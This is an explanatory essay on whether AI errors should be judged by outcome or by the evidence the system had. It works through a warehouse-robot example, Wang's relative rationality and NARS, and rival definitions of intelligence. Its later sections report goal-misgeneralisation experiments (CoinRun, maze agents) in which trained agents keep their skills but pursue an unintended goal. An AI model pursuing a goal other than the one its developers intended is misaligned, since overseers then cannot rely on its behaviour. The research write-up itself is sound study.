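# Judging AI Errors by the Evidence the System Had or by the Outcome

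## Two standards for judging an error

When an AI system's error causes harm, people can judge the error by its outcome or by how well the system used the evidence it had. Engineers face this choice when they write safety requirements, and courts face it when they decide who pays. People have long faced the same question about human conduct, as in surgery and road accidents. It is harder to answer for machines that learn, because their behavior depends partly on past experience that no designer specified. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang builds a theory of intelligence on the idea that a system can adapt properly to its past and still be wrong about the future.

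Suppose a robot carries stock around a warehouse, and part of its route runs over removable floor panels of one type. It has crossed these panels 20 times with similar loads without a problem. Nothing in its sensor readings, map or instructions marks the next panel as different. On the 21st crossing, the panel gives way, the robot tips over, and the falling load injures a worker.

Under the outcome standard, an action is good or bad depending on what it caused. The crossing caused an injury, so it was a bad action. The 20 earlier crossings and what the robot could have detected are irrelevant to this judgment. An investigator who applies this standard only has to establish that the crossing caused the injury.

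Under the evidence standard, an action is good if it was a good response to the evidence, time and computing power the system had when it acted, and bad otherwise. The robot had 20 successes, no failures and no warning. On that record, crossing looks reasonable, so the verdict is that the robot acted well but the result was bad. This investigator has more work to do because she needs the log of past crossings, the sensor data, the time the robot had to choose, and the other routes open to it.

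Somebody might object that 20 crossings are too few to rely on when people are working nearby. That objection may be right, and it falls under the evidence standard because it concerns what the record supported at the moment of crossing. Someone who applies the evidence standard can agree that the crossing caused a real injury and still find nothing wrong with the choice to cross.

The difference is easier to see with four versions of the robot side by side. In the lower row, the robot has a tilt sensor that reports the sagging panel before the robot drives onto it.

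| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasonable action** | After 20 safe crossings and no warning, the robot crosses. The panel holds. | After 20 safe crossings and no warning, the robot crosses. The panel gives way and the load injures a worker. (Unlucky care) |
| **Unreasonable action** | The sensor reports a sagging panel. The robot crosses anyway, and the panel holds. (Lucky recklessness) | The sensor reports a sagging panel. The robot crosses anyway, the panel gives way and the load injures a worker. |

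A judge who goes by outcomes passes both robots in the left-hand column, while one who goes by evidence passes both in the upper row. They disagree about the careful robot that causes harm and the reckless robot that doesn't. The reckless robot's error is easier to miss, because a crossing that hurts nobody rarely leads to an investigation. The psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988) similarly observe in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that nobody usually sets up a commission of inquiry into a government policy that turned out well.

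Philosophers discuss similar cases with human drivers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two drivers who take every precaution, one of whom kills a dog that runs out in front of the car. It also describes two otherwise conscientious people who forget to have their brakes checked. Both have brake failure, but only one has a child in his path. The members of each pair differ in resultant luck, which is luck in how things turn out. Most people seem reluctant to blame the careful driver who hit the dog more than the one who did not. Yet they tend to blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose victim tripped as the bullet arrived, although neither gunman controlled whether his victim tripped. People seem to use both standards in ordinary moral judgment, and philosophers dispute whether they can do so consistently.

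### How knowledge of the result affects the judge

Baron and Hershey tested whether people can judge a decision separately from its outcome when they try. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), with a reminder to rate the thinking behind the decision. In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Although the physician had the same information in both versions, the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

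Across all the matched cases, students rated the lucky decision 0.70 points higher on average. The effect was modest and the sample small, and in 46.4% of the pairs the rating did not change. Many students said they had remembered their answer to the earlier version and repeated it, which would have hidden part of the effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, did not show both versions to the same person and still found the effect. Baron and Hershey call it outcome bias and distinguish it from hindsight bias, in which people who know the result overestimate how probable it looked beforehand. The students in their experiment were given the probabilities, so a mistaken estimate of the odds could not easily explain the gap.

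A result can still be useful to someone who applies the evidence standard. Baron and Hershey sort information by who has it: some only the actor had, some only the judge has, and some both share. Suppose an inspector arrives at the warehouse and finds a collapsed panel and no logs. She does not know what the robot's sensors had detected, and the collapse gives her a fair reason to suspect that they had detected a warning sign. Once she recovers the logs and sees 20 clean crossings and no warning, she can learn nothing more from the collapse about the quality of that decision.

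Although the failure cannot count against the 21st crossing, it can count heavily against the 22nd. The robot's record is now 20 successes and one failure, and a robot that drove onto the next panel as though the record were still perfect would be ignoring evidence it had.

### Adaptive systems and insufficient knowledge

The 20 crossings matter to the verdict on the robot because the robot learns from them. An adaptive system's behaviour depends on what it has learned as well as on its original design. In *Intelligence defined*, a section of his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang contrasts such systems with what he calls instinctive ones, which always give the same problem the same solution. His main example is a conventional computer program. A robot that follows a route fixed by an engineer would be instinctive in this sense. A thousand crossings would change nothing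 in it, so judging whether the route was reasonable would require looking at what the engineer knew. With an adaptive robot, the evidence also includes what the machine gathered itself. Two such robots can leave the factory identical and, after a month in different warehouses, treat the same panel differently.

Wang thinks that a system of this kind works under a permanent shortage of knowledge and resources. His Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources (AIKR) is that an intelligent system cannot generally count on having enough of either. Knowledge is sufficient for a problem if the system knows a procedure that solves it perfectly, and resources are sufficient if the system has enough of them, above all time, to run that procedure. Wang breaks the assumption down into three conditions.

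The system is finite, meaning that its speed and memory stay roughly constant over any given period and it has to manage them itself. *Intelligence under restriction*, another section of Wang's book, gives the example of saving a file to a full disk. On an ordinary computer the user has to decide what to delete, but a finite system in Wang's sense would have to make that decision itself. The warehouse robot cannot keep every vibration reading from every crossing, and it may discard one that later turns out to matter.

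The system works in real time, which means that new tasks can arrive at any moment and an answer loses value the longer it takes. Wang's example is a program that needs three seconds to solve a problem. A user who can wait only two seconds gets no answer, and waiting four seconds longer than necessary brings no further benefit. When someone steps into the aisle in front of the robot, a detailed calculation of the safest path is worthless if it finishes after the collision.

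The system is open, meaning that its designers put no limit on the content of the tasks and evidence it may meet, even where new evidence contradicts what it has learned. The robot must respond sensibly if, after it has made 20 safe crossings, a technician sends it a message that panels of this type are weak or a manager asks it to carry a kind of load it has never carried. Wang states that openness covers the content of information but not its form, so a robot without a microphone cannot take account of a creaking floor.

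"Insufficient" is a stronger word here than "limited". A pocket calculator has very little memory, but it has enough because it only accepts sums it can handle. A system under AIKR cannot limit its tasks this way, because it is open to tasks beyond its competence. Wang adds that the assumption describes a system's overall situation, so its knowledge and time may well be enough for easy tasks. On harder tasks, there is always some risk that the future will not resemble the past, or that the system will run out of time before it finds a better option. A system that meets all three conditions will therefore make some errors however well it is built, and the two standards lead to different judgments of those errors.

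### Where a language model gets its experience

The robot's experience can be pictured as a list of crossings, but a present-day language model's is more complicated. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside the network. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights further by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. The reward may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check of whether mathematics or code is correct. The model also has a context window, the material it can take in while it works on a request, including instructions, documents, the conversation so far, and the results of any tools it has used.

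These sources differ in how long their effects last. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) separates methods that change a model's weights from methods that leave the weights alone and work through prompts or an external memory. If a language model steered the warehouse robot, the record of the 20 crossings would probably be in its context window or a memory file, and the crossings would affect the weights only if somebody trained the model on them. A model that started a new session without the file would have no record of them. This matters for the evidence standard, which concerns what the system had when it acted, because a system can have crossed 20 times without having the record of those crossings available.

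Wang doubts that language models fit his picture. In slides for a 2025 talk, *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning*, he describes them as summarising statistical patterns in human linguistic behaviour. He contrasts them with his own reasoning system, NARS, whose behaviour depends on its own experience, which may differ from a human's. The contrast is weaker for recent agents because, as Jiang and colleagues report, they accumulate lasting memories and reusable skills as they work. In either case, "training history" can cover everything a system has learned from: its training data, feedback, and what it has encountered since release.

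### Fault, defect, liability, and the people involved

The verdicts so far have concerned the robot's action, but deciding who should answer for the injury requires three more terms. Fault is a failure to meet a standard of conduct that applied to the one who acted. A defect is a product's failure to provide the safety people are entitled to expect, whether or not anyone was careless. Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation, and it may rest on fault, on a defect, or on neither. The law treats these grounds separately. Under recital 9 of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which deals with defective products, an injured person may still have a separate claim in national law based on a warranty or on fault.

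The developer is whoever designs and trains the system, and the operator is whoever puts it to use, sets its tasks or supervises it. In the example, the developer is the company that built the robot and trained its navigation software. The firm that runs the warehouse and the shift supervisor who oversees the robot's work are both operators. One company can hold both roles. If the warehouse firm retrains the robot on its own delivery logs, it takes on part of the developer's role and shares responsibility for the training the robot has had by the time it reaches the 21st panel. The company that made the panel is neither developer nor operator, even if the panel was defective.

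## Wang's relative rationality: adaptation as an attempt

Wang's defence of the evidence standard starts from how a permanent shortage of knowledge and resources affects what can count as a correct answer. Wang argues that a system open to anything the future may bring can never be certain of a prediction, however well past experience supports it. Twenty safe crossings do not guarantee that the next will be safe, and neither would 20,000. Time pressure is a separate difficulty. A system that has to answer soon must leave some possibilities unexamined, including some it knows are relevant, and any of these might have led it to a better choice. The warehouse robot, for example, may have learned that damp weakens floor panels but have no time to check for damp before the next delivery.

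Wang concludes that a system in this position cannot find absolutely correct or optimal solutions. He denies that all strategies are therefore equally good, which would make a robot that chooses its routes at random no worse than one that keeps a record. A system can use its experience to predict what is coming and to decide which possibilities are important enough to spend its limited time on. Wang calls this adaptation. He calls the standard it meets relative rationality, which means getting the best result that the available knowledge and resources allow. "Best" has to mean best as far as the system could tell when it acted, because otherwise its rationality would depend on the outcome.

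The standard is relative in that the same action can be rational for one system and irrational for another. Suppose a second robot has also made 20 safe crossings, but its memory contains a report that a panel of this type collapsed at another site. If it had time to consult the report but ignored it and drove on, it acted less rationally than the robot without the report, even if both panels held.

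Wang argues that the shortage of knowledge and time exists when the system starts on a task, since at that point it has no procedure that it knows will work. One might object that a system which solves the problem must have had enough of both, but on Wang's account a later success does not change what the system lacked at the start.

### The attempt and its consequence

Wang's argument bears on errors because "adaptation", as Wang uses the word, "refers to the attempt, not the consequence". A system adjusts its behaviour to its past experience, and the adjustment helps only if the future resembles the past in the relevant respects. The system can assume that resemblance but has no guarantee of it, not even, Wang adds, in the form of a probability distribution. A roulette player cannot know where the ball will land but does know the odds. The robot does not know what share of the panels are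 weak, and that share may change with the next shipment.

Suppose that over its 20 crossings the robot gradually stopped slowing down for these panels, because slowing down took time and nothing ever happened. On the 21st crossing it falls at full speed and injures the worker more severely than if it had learned nothing. Wang still counts an adjustment that fails or makes matters worse as adaptive if it was a proper response to the system's past experience. Later experience doesn't change that. A critic of the robot would have to show that 20 crossings were too little evidence to justify dropping the precaution.

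An "attempt" in Wang's sense requires a system to act on what it has learned. Effort and good intentions are not enough, although people credit them in everyday speech when they say "at least he tried." If the robot recorded the collapse but planned its routes exactly as before, it would fail his test. Wang treats a system that acknowledges its lack of knowledge but does nothing about it the same as one that denies the lack.

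Wang also distinguishes this kind of adaptation from evolution, in which changes arise independently of experience and later experience determines which of them last. A manufacturer could improve its robots that way by giving a thousand of them random speed settings and keeping the settings of those that had the fewest accidents. Only results would count, and nobody could call a discarded setting a reasonable response to anything. Adaptation in Wang's sense happens within the lifetime of one system, and the system's past experience shapes the change, so a judge can assess the change before seeing how it turns out.

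Wang's reason for wanting adaptive systems depends partly on how well they tend to perform. He accepts that an intelligent system does not always work better than one with fixed responses. In a warehouse where nothing changed, a robot with a fixed route would be simpler and more efficient than an adaptive one. In a completely unpredictable building, neither would do well. The adaptive robot works better where things change, but slowly enough for the past to be some guide. A proper adjustment can fail, but if proper adjustments nearly always failed, it would be hard to see why anyone should want a machine that makes them.

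### How NARS grades a belief

NARS, the reasoning system Wang built on this theory, defines precisely what a proper response to experience is. Wang defines the truth-value of a belief in NARS as the degree to which evidence supports it, whereas conventional logic treats a statement as either true or false. The system revises this value as it gains experience. Wang calls its logic Non-Axiomatic Logic because the system has no axioms that are safe from revision.

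Take the belief that panels of this type hold the robot's weight. Let *w* be the number of relevant observations and *w*⁺ the number of those that support the belief. NARS then uses three quantities:

- frequency: *f* = *w*⁺ / *w*
- confidence: *c* = *w* / (*w* + *k*)
- expectation: *e* = *c*(*f* − 0.5) + 0.5

Frequency is the share of the evidence that is favourable. Confidence depends only on the amount of evidence. It starts at 0 and approaches 1 without reaching it, so new evidence can always change a belief. The designer chooses the positive constant *k*. When *k* = 1, confidence is the present evidence as a share of what the total would be after one more observation. Expectation combines frequency and confidence into a single number for making decisions. It lies between the frequency and 0.5, which stands for complete ignorance, and is closer to 0.5 when there is less evidence.

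After 20 safe crossings and no failures, with *k* = 1, the frequency is 20/20 = 1 and the confidence is 20/21, or about 0.952. The expectation is 0.952 × 0.5 + 0.5, or about 0.976. After the collapse, the frequency drops to 20/21, the confidence rises to 21/22, and the expectation falls to about 0.932.

| The robot's record | *f* | *c* (*k* = 1) | *e* (*k* = 1) | *e* (*k* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
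| 1 safe crossing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.545 |
| 20 safe crossings | 1 | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.833 |
| 20 safe crossings, 1 collapse | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.932 | 0.806 |

The robot still expects the next panel to hold because the collapse is only one of 21 observations in its record, although it looks decisive to the people who saw it. The confidence rises slightly after the collapse, from 0.952 to 0.955, because failures also count as evidence.

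The expectation simplifies to (*w*⁺ + *k*/2) / (*w* + *k*). This is the fraction of safe crossings the robot would get if it added *k* imaginary crossings, half of them safe, to its record. With *k* = 2, it is the rule of succession, which Laplace proposed in the eighteenth century for estimating an event's probability from past cases. For a simple tally like the robot's, NARS and a probability theorist can therefore reach very similar estimates. Wang nevertheless maintains that truth-values are not probabilities. A probability is a single number, while a truth-value also records how much evidence it is based on. He adds that probability theory requires beliefs to be consistent with one another, and that a system short of time cannot keep all its beliefs consistent.

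The last column of the table shows a difficulty in using these formulas to judge a robot. With *k* = 10, the same 20 crossings support an expectation of only 0.833. Both robots responded to the record as designed, and nothing in the record shows which value of *k* was right. An inspector can check whether a robot calculated correctly from its evidence, but she has to judge separately whether its designer made it too quick to trust a short run of successes.

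The expectation also doesn't account for how bad a collapse would be. An expectation of 0.932 means odds of about 14 to 1 that the panel will hold. Those odds may be good enough when the load is paper towels and the floor is empty, but they are far too low if someone is standing beside the panel. To decide whether to cross, the robot has to consider its goals and the harm a collapse would do along with the expectation.

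### Human biases as adaptation

Wang applies the same reasoning to people. He reports that NARS reproduces several of the biases and fallacies that psychologists have found in human judgment, and he regards these as inevitable in any system that adapts with too little knowledge and time. In his view, psychologists misclassified them because they judged people by the standards of classical logic and probability theory, both of which ignore these limits.

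His 2001 paper discusses a famous example, the selection task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. An experimenter lays out four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7 and states the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The participant has to pick which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. In classical logic, only a counterexample can decide this, and only the E and the 7 could be counterexamples. Many people pick the E and the 4 instead.

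Turning over the 4 cannot refute the rule, but a vowel on the back would make the card a supporting case, which counts as evidence under the frequency formula. Someone used to beliefs that are never finally proved or refuted has a reason to look for such cases. That makes the choice of the 4 understandable, but it does not explain why people leave out the 7, which could reveal a counterexample.

This defence needs care, because almost any mistake can look like good adaptation if we are free to imagine the shortage that produced it. The students in Baron and Hershey's experiment rated the surgeon's decision lower when the patient died, although they knew the odds. Wang could reply that they were applying a habit from situations where results are often the only evidence available. That may be correct, but he would need separate evidence for it.

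### Simon, Russell, and Legg and Hutter

Other theorists had fitted rationality to limited means before Wang, who acknowledges the influence of Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI. Under Simon's bounded rationality, a decision maker doesn't have to look infinitely far ahead, weigh the whole range of human values or connect each problem with every other. A robot on Simon's model could stop searching once it found a route that was good enough. Crossing after 20 successes would probably meet Simon's standard as easily as it meets Wang's.

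Wang and Simon differ over which tasks a system has to take on. Wang thinks that bounded rationality accounts for a system being finite, but not for its need to work in real time and be open to novelty. A robot could meet Simon's standard by refusing any load it had never carried, while Wang requires it to respond sensibly with whatever it knows. He notes that Simon's own programs, such as the General Problem Solver, did not work in real time or revise their rules of thumb through learning. In *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011), he argues that minor revisions of traditional models are not enough, and that a new model has to start from the shortage of knowledge and resources.

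The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a standard called bounded optimality, under which a judge looks past the single decision to the program that produced it. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the machine's environment. In symbols, the best program is

*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), taken over all programs *l* that machine *M* can run,

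where *E* is the environment and *V* is the program's expected score there. Because *V* is an average, one unlucky collapse does not count against a program. The environment counts for a great deal, though, including facts about it that the robot has had no chance to discover.

Suppose there are two warehouses in which every crossing goes over a different panel. In the first, one panel in 1,000 is weak, and a robot has a 98% chance of making 20 safe crossings in a row. In the second, one panel in ten is weak, and the chance is only 12%. If a robot from each warehouse has made 20 safe crossings with no warnings, the two are equally rational under relative rationality when they drive onto the next panel, because they have the same evidence. Under bounded optimality, the program in the second warehouse may well be a bad one, because a crude program that always took the long way round and never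 learned anything could score higher there. A careful reasoner can therefore fail Russell's test because it fits its surroundings badly.

Wang objects that Russell's formal definition selects one program from a given set, whereas NARS has to assemble a new procedure for each problem out of small steps, under time pressure that varies unpredictably. These procedures do not repeat exactly, so he thinks complexity theory, the mathematics of how much time and memory a computation needs, cannot analyse them. This is a good objection to using bounded optimality as a recipe for building NARS, but a weaker one to using it to evaluate a finished robot. An engineer who knows how many panels are weak can compare two robots by their average results without knowing how either reasons. She would be judging how well each robot suits the building, which can be poorly even if its reasoning was not at fault.

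Results have a still larger role in the definition that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, quotes it: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." He finds two ideas in the sentence. "Achieving goals" is about skill at particular tasks, and "a wide range of environments" is about generality and adaptation. Legg and Hutter's formula puts both into one number:

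Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

Here π is the agent and *V*(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments get more weight.

The formula is of little use for judging an accident, even though it contains only expected results. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a million, and any real warehouse would take far more bits. So a robot could injure workers every week in one building and lose almost none of its score.

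Wang objects mainly to the theory's lack of resource limits. AIXI, its ideal agent, has infinite computing power, and Legg and Hutter consider it superfluous or wrong to include resource limits in a definition of intelligence. Wang points out that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, explicit or implicit. People also don't usually consider it intelligent to work through every possibility and pick the best, which he thinks is essentially how AIXI operates. The disagreement matters for judging errors because an agent with unlimited computing power never has to skip a relevant possibility. A judge who compared the robot with AIXI would therefore not excuse it for having no time to check for damp.

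### Should success count for more?

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which had published Wang's article, printed several commentaries on it in 2020. The one most relevant to the evidence standard is by Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*. They agree that coping with too little knowledge is a key mark of intelligence, and they welcome Wang's move away from defining intelligence purely by capability. But they think he moved slightly too far, and they describe two kinds of intelligent agent that his definition risks leaving out.

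Crosby and Shevlin describe a "Resilient Expert" as an agent with so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely lacks what it needs. Their example is a bee, which navigates by landmarks, the position of the sun and, on overcast days, the polarisation of light, while also keeping track of its own speed and direction. Their example of a "Fragile Genius" is a composer of dazzling symphonies who cannot reliably feed or clothe himself and copes badly with anything unexpected. They think most people are fragile in this way, since few of us could find food or build a shelter without the knowledge and technology of our society. They conclude that the definition should give more prominence to the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do and its success at them.

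Wang's assumption allows for some easy tasks, so it might account for the bee, whose navigation is a single task. Crosby and Shevlin anticipate this answer and ask the reader to imagine an expert with ample knowledge in every domain. If such an agent could exist, their example shows that people use the word "intelligent" more widely than Wang does, but not that a failure makes good reasoning bad. The objection still matters in practice, because a warehouse manager wants a robot to be reliable as well as relatively rational. She would rather have a robot that never meets a doubtful panel because it has a floor scanner than one that reasons flawlessly about doubtful panels and sometimes falls through them.

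Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, is far more favourable. He has written several papers with Wang and calls the definition the most important one proposed to date. But he finds "adaptation" too loose a word, since even sand adapts to the shape of the bucket it is poured into. He would add that the adaptation must be "discretionarily constrained", meaning that the agent or somebody else can place arbitrary limits on it, such as doing the dishes without breaking them or doing them before noon. For the warehouse robot, such a limit might be never to cross a removable panel while a person is within five metres. A robot that learned from 20 safe crossings to ignore that limit would have adapted to its record but still done something wrong. Thórisson's addition therefore allows for rules that a good record does not justify dropping.

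In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, the computer scientist Peter Stone (2020) accepts the definition as one working definition among many, but doubts that it is exact enough. He says that nobody can understand it without the two and a half pages of explanation that follow it, and that the phrase "adapt to its environment" does not by itself imply any requirements about beliefs, actions or tasks. An inspector told only that a robot must adapt properly would have the same problem, because she could not say whether 20 crossings justified full speed. She could get a starting figure from the NARS formulas, but only for a system that keeps its evidence in that form. A neural network contains no tally of safe and unsafe crossings for her to check.

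Wang's response to the commentaries appeared in the same journal issue as Thórisson's piece. Adaptation seems to have remained central to his theory since then, judging by the title of the Chinese book his *Curriculum Vitae* lists for 2026, *Intelligence Theory: The Logic of Adaptation*. He returned to the role of task success in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022). There he distinguishes a system's score on a set of problems at time *t*, *S*(*t*), from the rate at which the score changes, *S*′(*t*). He calls the score skill or expertise, and he thinks the rate of change is closer to what people mean by intelligence.

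Suppose one robot handles 95 out of 100 test panels correctly in March and again in June, while another improves from 70 to 85. The first is more skilled throughout, but only the second has learned anything. Wang suggests that people tend to confuse skill with learning because humans start with similar abilities, so whoever scores higher at a given age has usually learned faster. The confusion does less harm with people than with computers, which can start at almost any level of skill. A conventional program's score never changes. In ordinary machine learning, the score rises during training and then levels off, whereas an adaptive system in Wang's sense keeps learning. Crosby and Shevlin had pointed out that some researchers in deep reinforcement learning also want systems that keep learning. An early obstacle was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned before.

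Wang's distinction lets task success matter without making it part of the definition of intelligence, so a manager who needs a robot in June can still choose the one that scores 95. But it also reopens the question of whether a system can be intelligent if its adjustments make things worse, which his remark about attempts seemed to have settled. If intelligence shows in how a score changes with experience, a robot whose adjustments keep lowering its score should count as unintelligent. Yet Wang wrote in 2019 that an adjustment that makes things worse can still be adaptive.

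The two positions are compatible if a score is only a sign of how well a system learns. Wang says each test contributes evidence about a system's intelligence, but none is conclusive. If the robot's score fell the week a shipment of weak panels arrived, an inspector would have little reason to blame its learning, though she would have good reason to look at how it learns if the panels were the same as before.

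## Which evidence counts, and when the system should have looked further

To judge whether the warehouse robot responded properly to its evidence, an inspector must first decide what counts as its evidence. Suppose the robot reaches its 21st panel with five minutes left to make a delivery. Its route planner uses only the tally of 20 safe crossings. The robot's memory also holds a maintenance notice advising vehicles to cross panels of this type at walking pace, but the planner never opens it. The robot's camera could photograph the panel's fixings in three seconds, and the photograph would show two missing bolts. The robot drives on at full speed and the panel gives way.

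If only the evidence the robot used counts, full speed was reasonable after 20 crossings without trouble. If everything in its memory counts, it was right to cross but should have slowed to walking pace. If evidence it could have obtained before the deadline also counts, it should not have crossed.

### Used, stored and obtainable evidence

Relative rationality doesn't settle the matter, because it requires the best result that the "available" knowledge allows, and the notice was available in one sense but not in another. The two senses also differ in Wang's own system, NARS, where a relevant belief can be in memory and play no part in a decision. NARS works on many tasks at once and divides its time among them according to priorities based on its experience. For each task it uses whichever related beliefs it selects at that moment, so it may handle the same task differently on two occasions.

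Counting only the evidence a system used is too lenient. No one could criticise a robot for ignoring a notice if its planner never opened any, so the manufacturer could protect its robots from criticism by making them consult less evidence. Counting everything in storage is too strict when the system has thousands of files and two seconds to act. A fair judge would count a stored item if the system had time to retrieve it and some reason to look for it. The maintenance notice clearly meets both conditions, since it concerned the type of panel the robot was about to cross and five minutes was plenty of time to read it.

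Obtainable evidence is harder to deal with because, after almost any accident, somebody can name a measurement that would have prevented it. If the robot had to act on everything such measurements would have shown, verdicts under the evidence standard would be nearly the same as under the outcome standard.

The solution is to judge the decision not to look separately from what looking would have revealed. The robot had no evidence that two bolts were missing, so the missing bolts cannot count against it. But it had evidence that a photograph took three seconds, that it had five minutes, and that a collapse could hurt someone. If those facts made the photograph worth taking, the robot was wrong to skip it, and would have been just as wrong if every bolt had been in place. Understood this way, a duty to inquire is part of the evidence standard, and when it applies depends on the stakes.

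### One history, several lessons: the CoinRun experiments

Suppose the robot made all 20 crossings in a dry month. Its record supports the rules "these panels hold" and "these panels hold when dry" equally well. Both rules lead to the same action until the first wet day. Even an inspector who knows the whole record can't tell from it which rule the robot should have learned.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced this situation with a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained a neural network by reinforcement learning on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of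 the level, next to a wall. After training, the researchers put it in random places.

The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when a system in a new situation keeps its skills but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, such as getting stuck or running into an enemy.

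The researchers also tested whether the agent might have learned to head for the end wall instead, by making that wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. The network's critic, a second part that estimates how much reward to expect from a given position, gave its highest estimates beside the wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. The same training had led one part of the network to move the agent right and the critic to rate positions near the wall highly, but neither had learned to value the coin.

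Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and reported success rates. Their standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels where the coin had been moved. A crude program that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50% by bumping into it. The trained agent's small lead probably came from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

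A human player would have gone for the coin, but people already know what coins are for in video games. The agent had only its training levels, where "going right earns reward" and "reaching the coin earns reward" would have had equal support by NARS's tally of evidence, so it is hard to say that the agent misread its evidence by favouring the first. A better criticism is that its training method selected one goal when the evidence supported both equally.

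Armstrong and colleagues tried a method that keeps both possibilities open. Their system, ACE, explored 50 of the changed levels without receiving any reward and formed two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. An agent that pursued both goals collected the coin in 65.42% of levels. When a person answered a single question by picking which of two pictures showed the intended goal, the figure rose about six percentage points to 71.70%, though the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. ACE is proprietary to the lead author's company, so the result needs independent confirmation.

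This problem can also arise outside this game, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states it in general terms. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. An agent trained in such an environment may pursue the wrong goal elsewhere, though the training method might happen to favour the right one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to explain how a model can draw the wrong general lesson from its training data.

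### How later experiments changed the picture

More varied training often helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original result and also found that the agent learned to find coins anywhere when they spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level.

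A few exceptions, however, are not always enough to teach a system the right goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse on three maze tasks. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" worked nearly as well as "go to the cheese". In two of the tasks, standard training kept producing the wrong goal until the right and wrong goals required different behavior in about 10% of the levels. In the third, about 1% was enough.

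Part of the reason is that rare levels have little effect on the average score. Suppose each level is scored from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 from its average score. Standard training optimizes that average and in practice stops near the maximum, so it can easily produce a mouse that ignores cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with training based on regret. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the best score anyone could expect there minus the score the policy can expect:

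*G*(π, θ) = max *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ), with the maximum taken over all policies π′.

Regret-based training is designed to minimise the worst regret on any level. The mouse that ignores cheese now has a regret of up to 1 on the rare levels, and the training program replays those levels until the mouse's behaviour changes. In the corner task, every regret-based method tested learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were of this rare kind, where standard training had failed. The strongest version succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it had the advantage of a separate program that calculated the exact best score for each level. In the most complex task, one regret-based method that had to estimate those scores did worse than standard training.

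The mice trained on levels from the same supply but learned different goals, because one method optimized for the average and the other for the worst case. So anyone who claims that a policy was a proper response to a system's history has to say which learning rule makes it proper. There is a good argument for the worst-case rule when a robot works near people, since somebody can get hurt in a situation too rare to have much effect on the robot's average.

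The contents of the record can also be less obvious than a tally suggests. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape. Most went through a second stage of training with a different object. Brown and Young then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 new environments and recorded its choices. The choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a simple ranking of objects correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often.

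Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did, although the rewards had not favoured either. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second stage did not reward. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. But order seems to matter less than the rest of the training history, since a model that ignored order predicted the choices almost as well as one that included it. The experiments used toy mazes, one kind of network and one training run per agent, so the details may not carry over to larger systems. Still, an inspector who saw only the last stage of training would have missed part of the explanation for what these agents did.

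### Stakes and the duty to inquire

Once an inspector knows what the system should have believed, she still has to weigh the harm it risked by acting on that belief.

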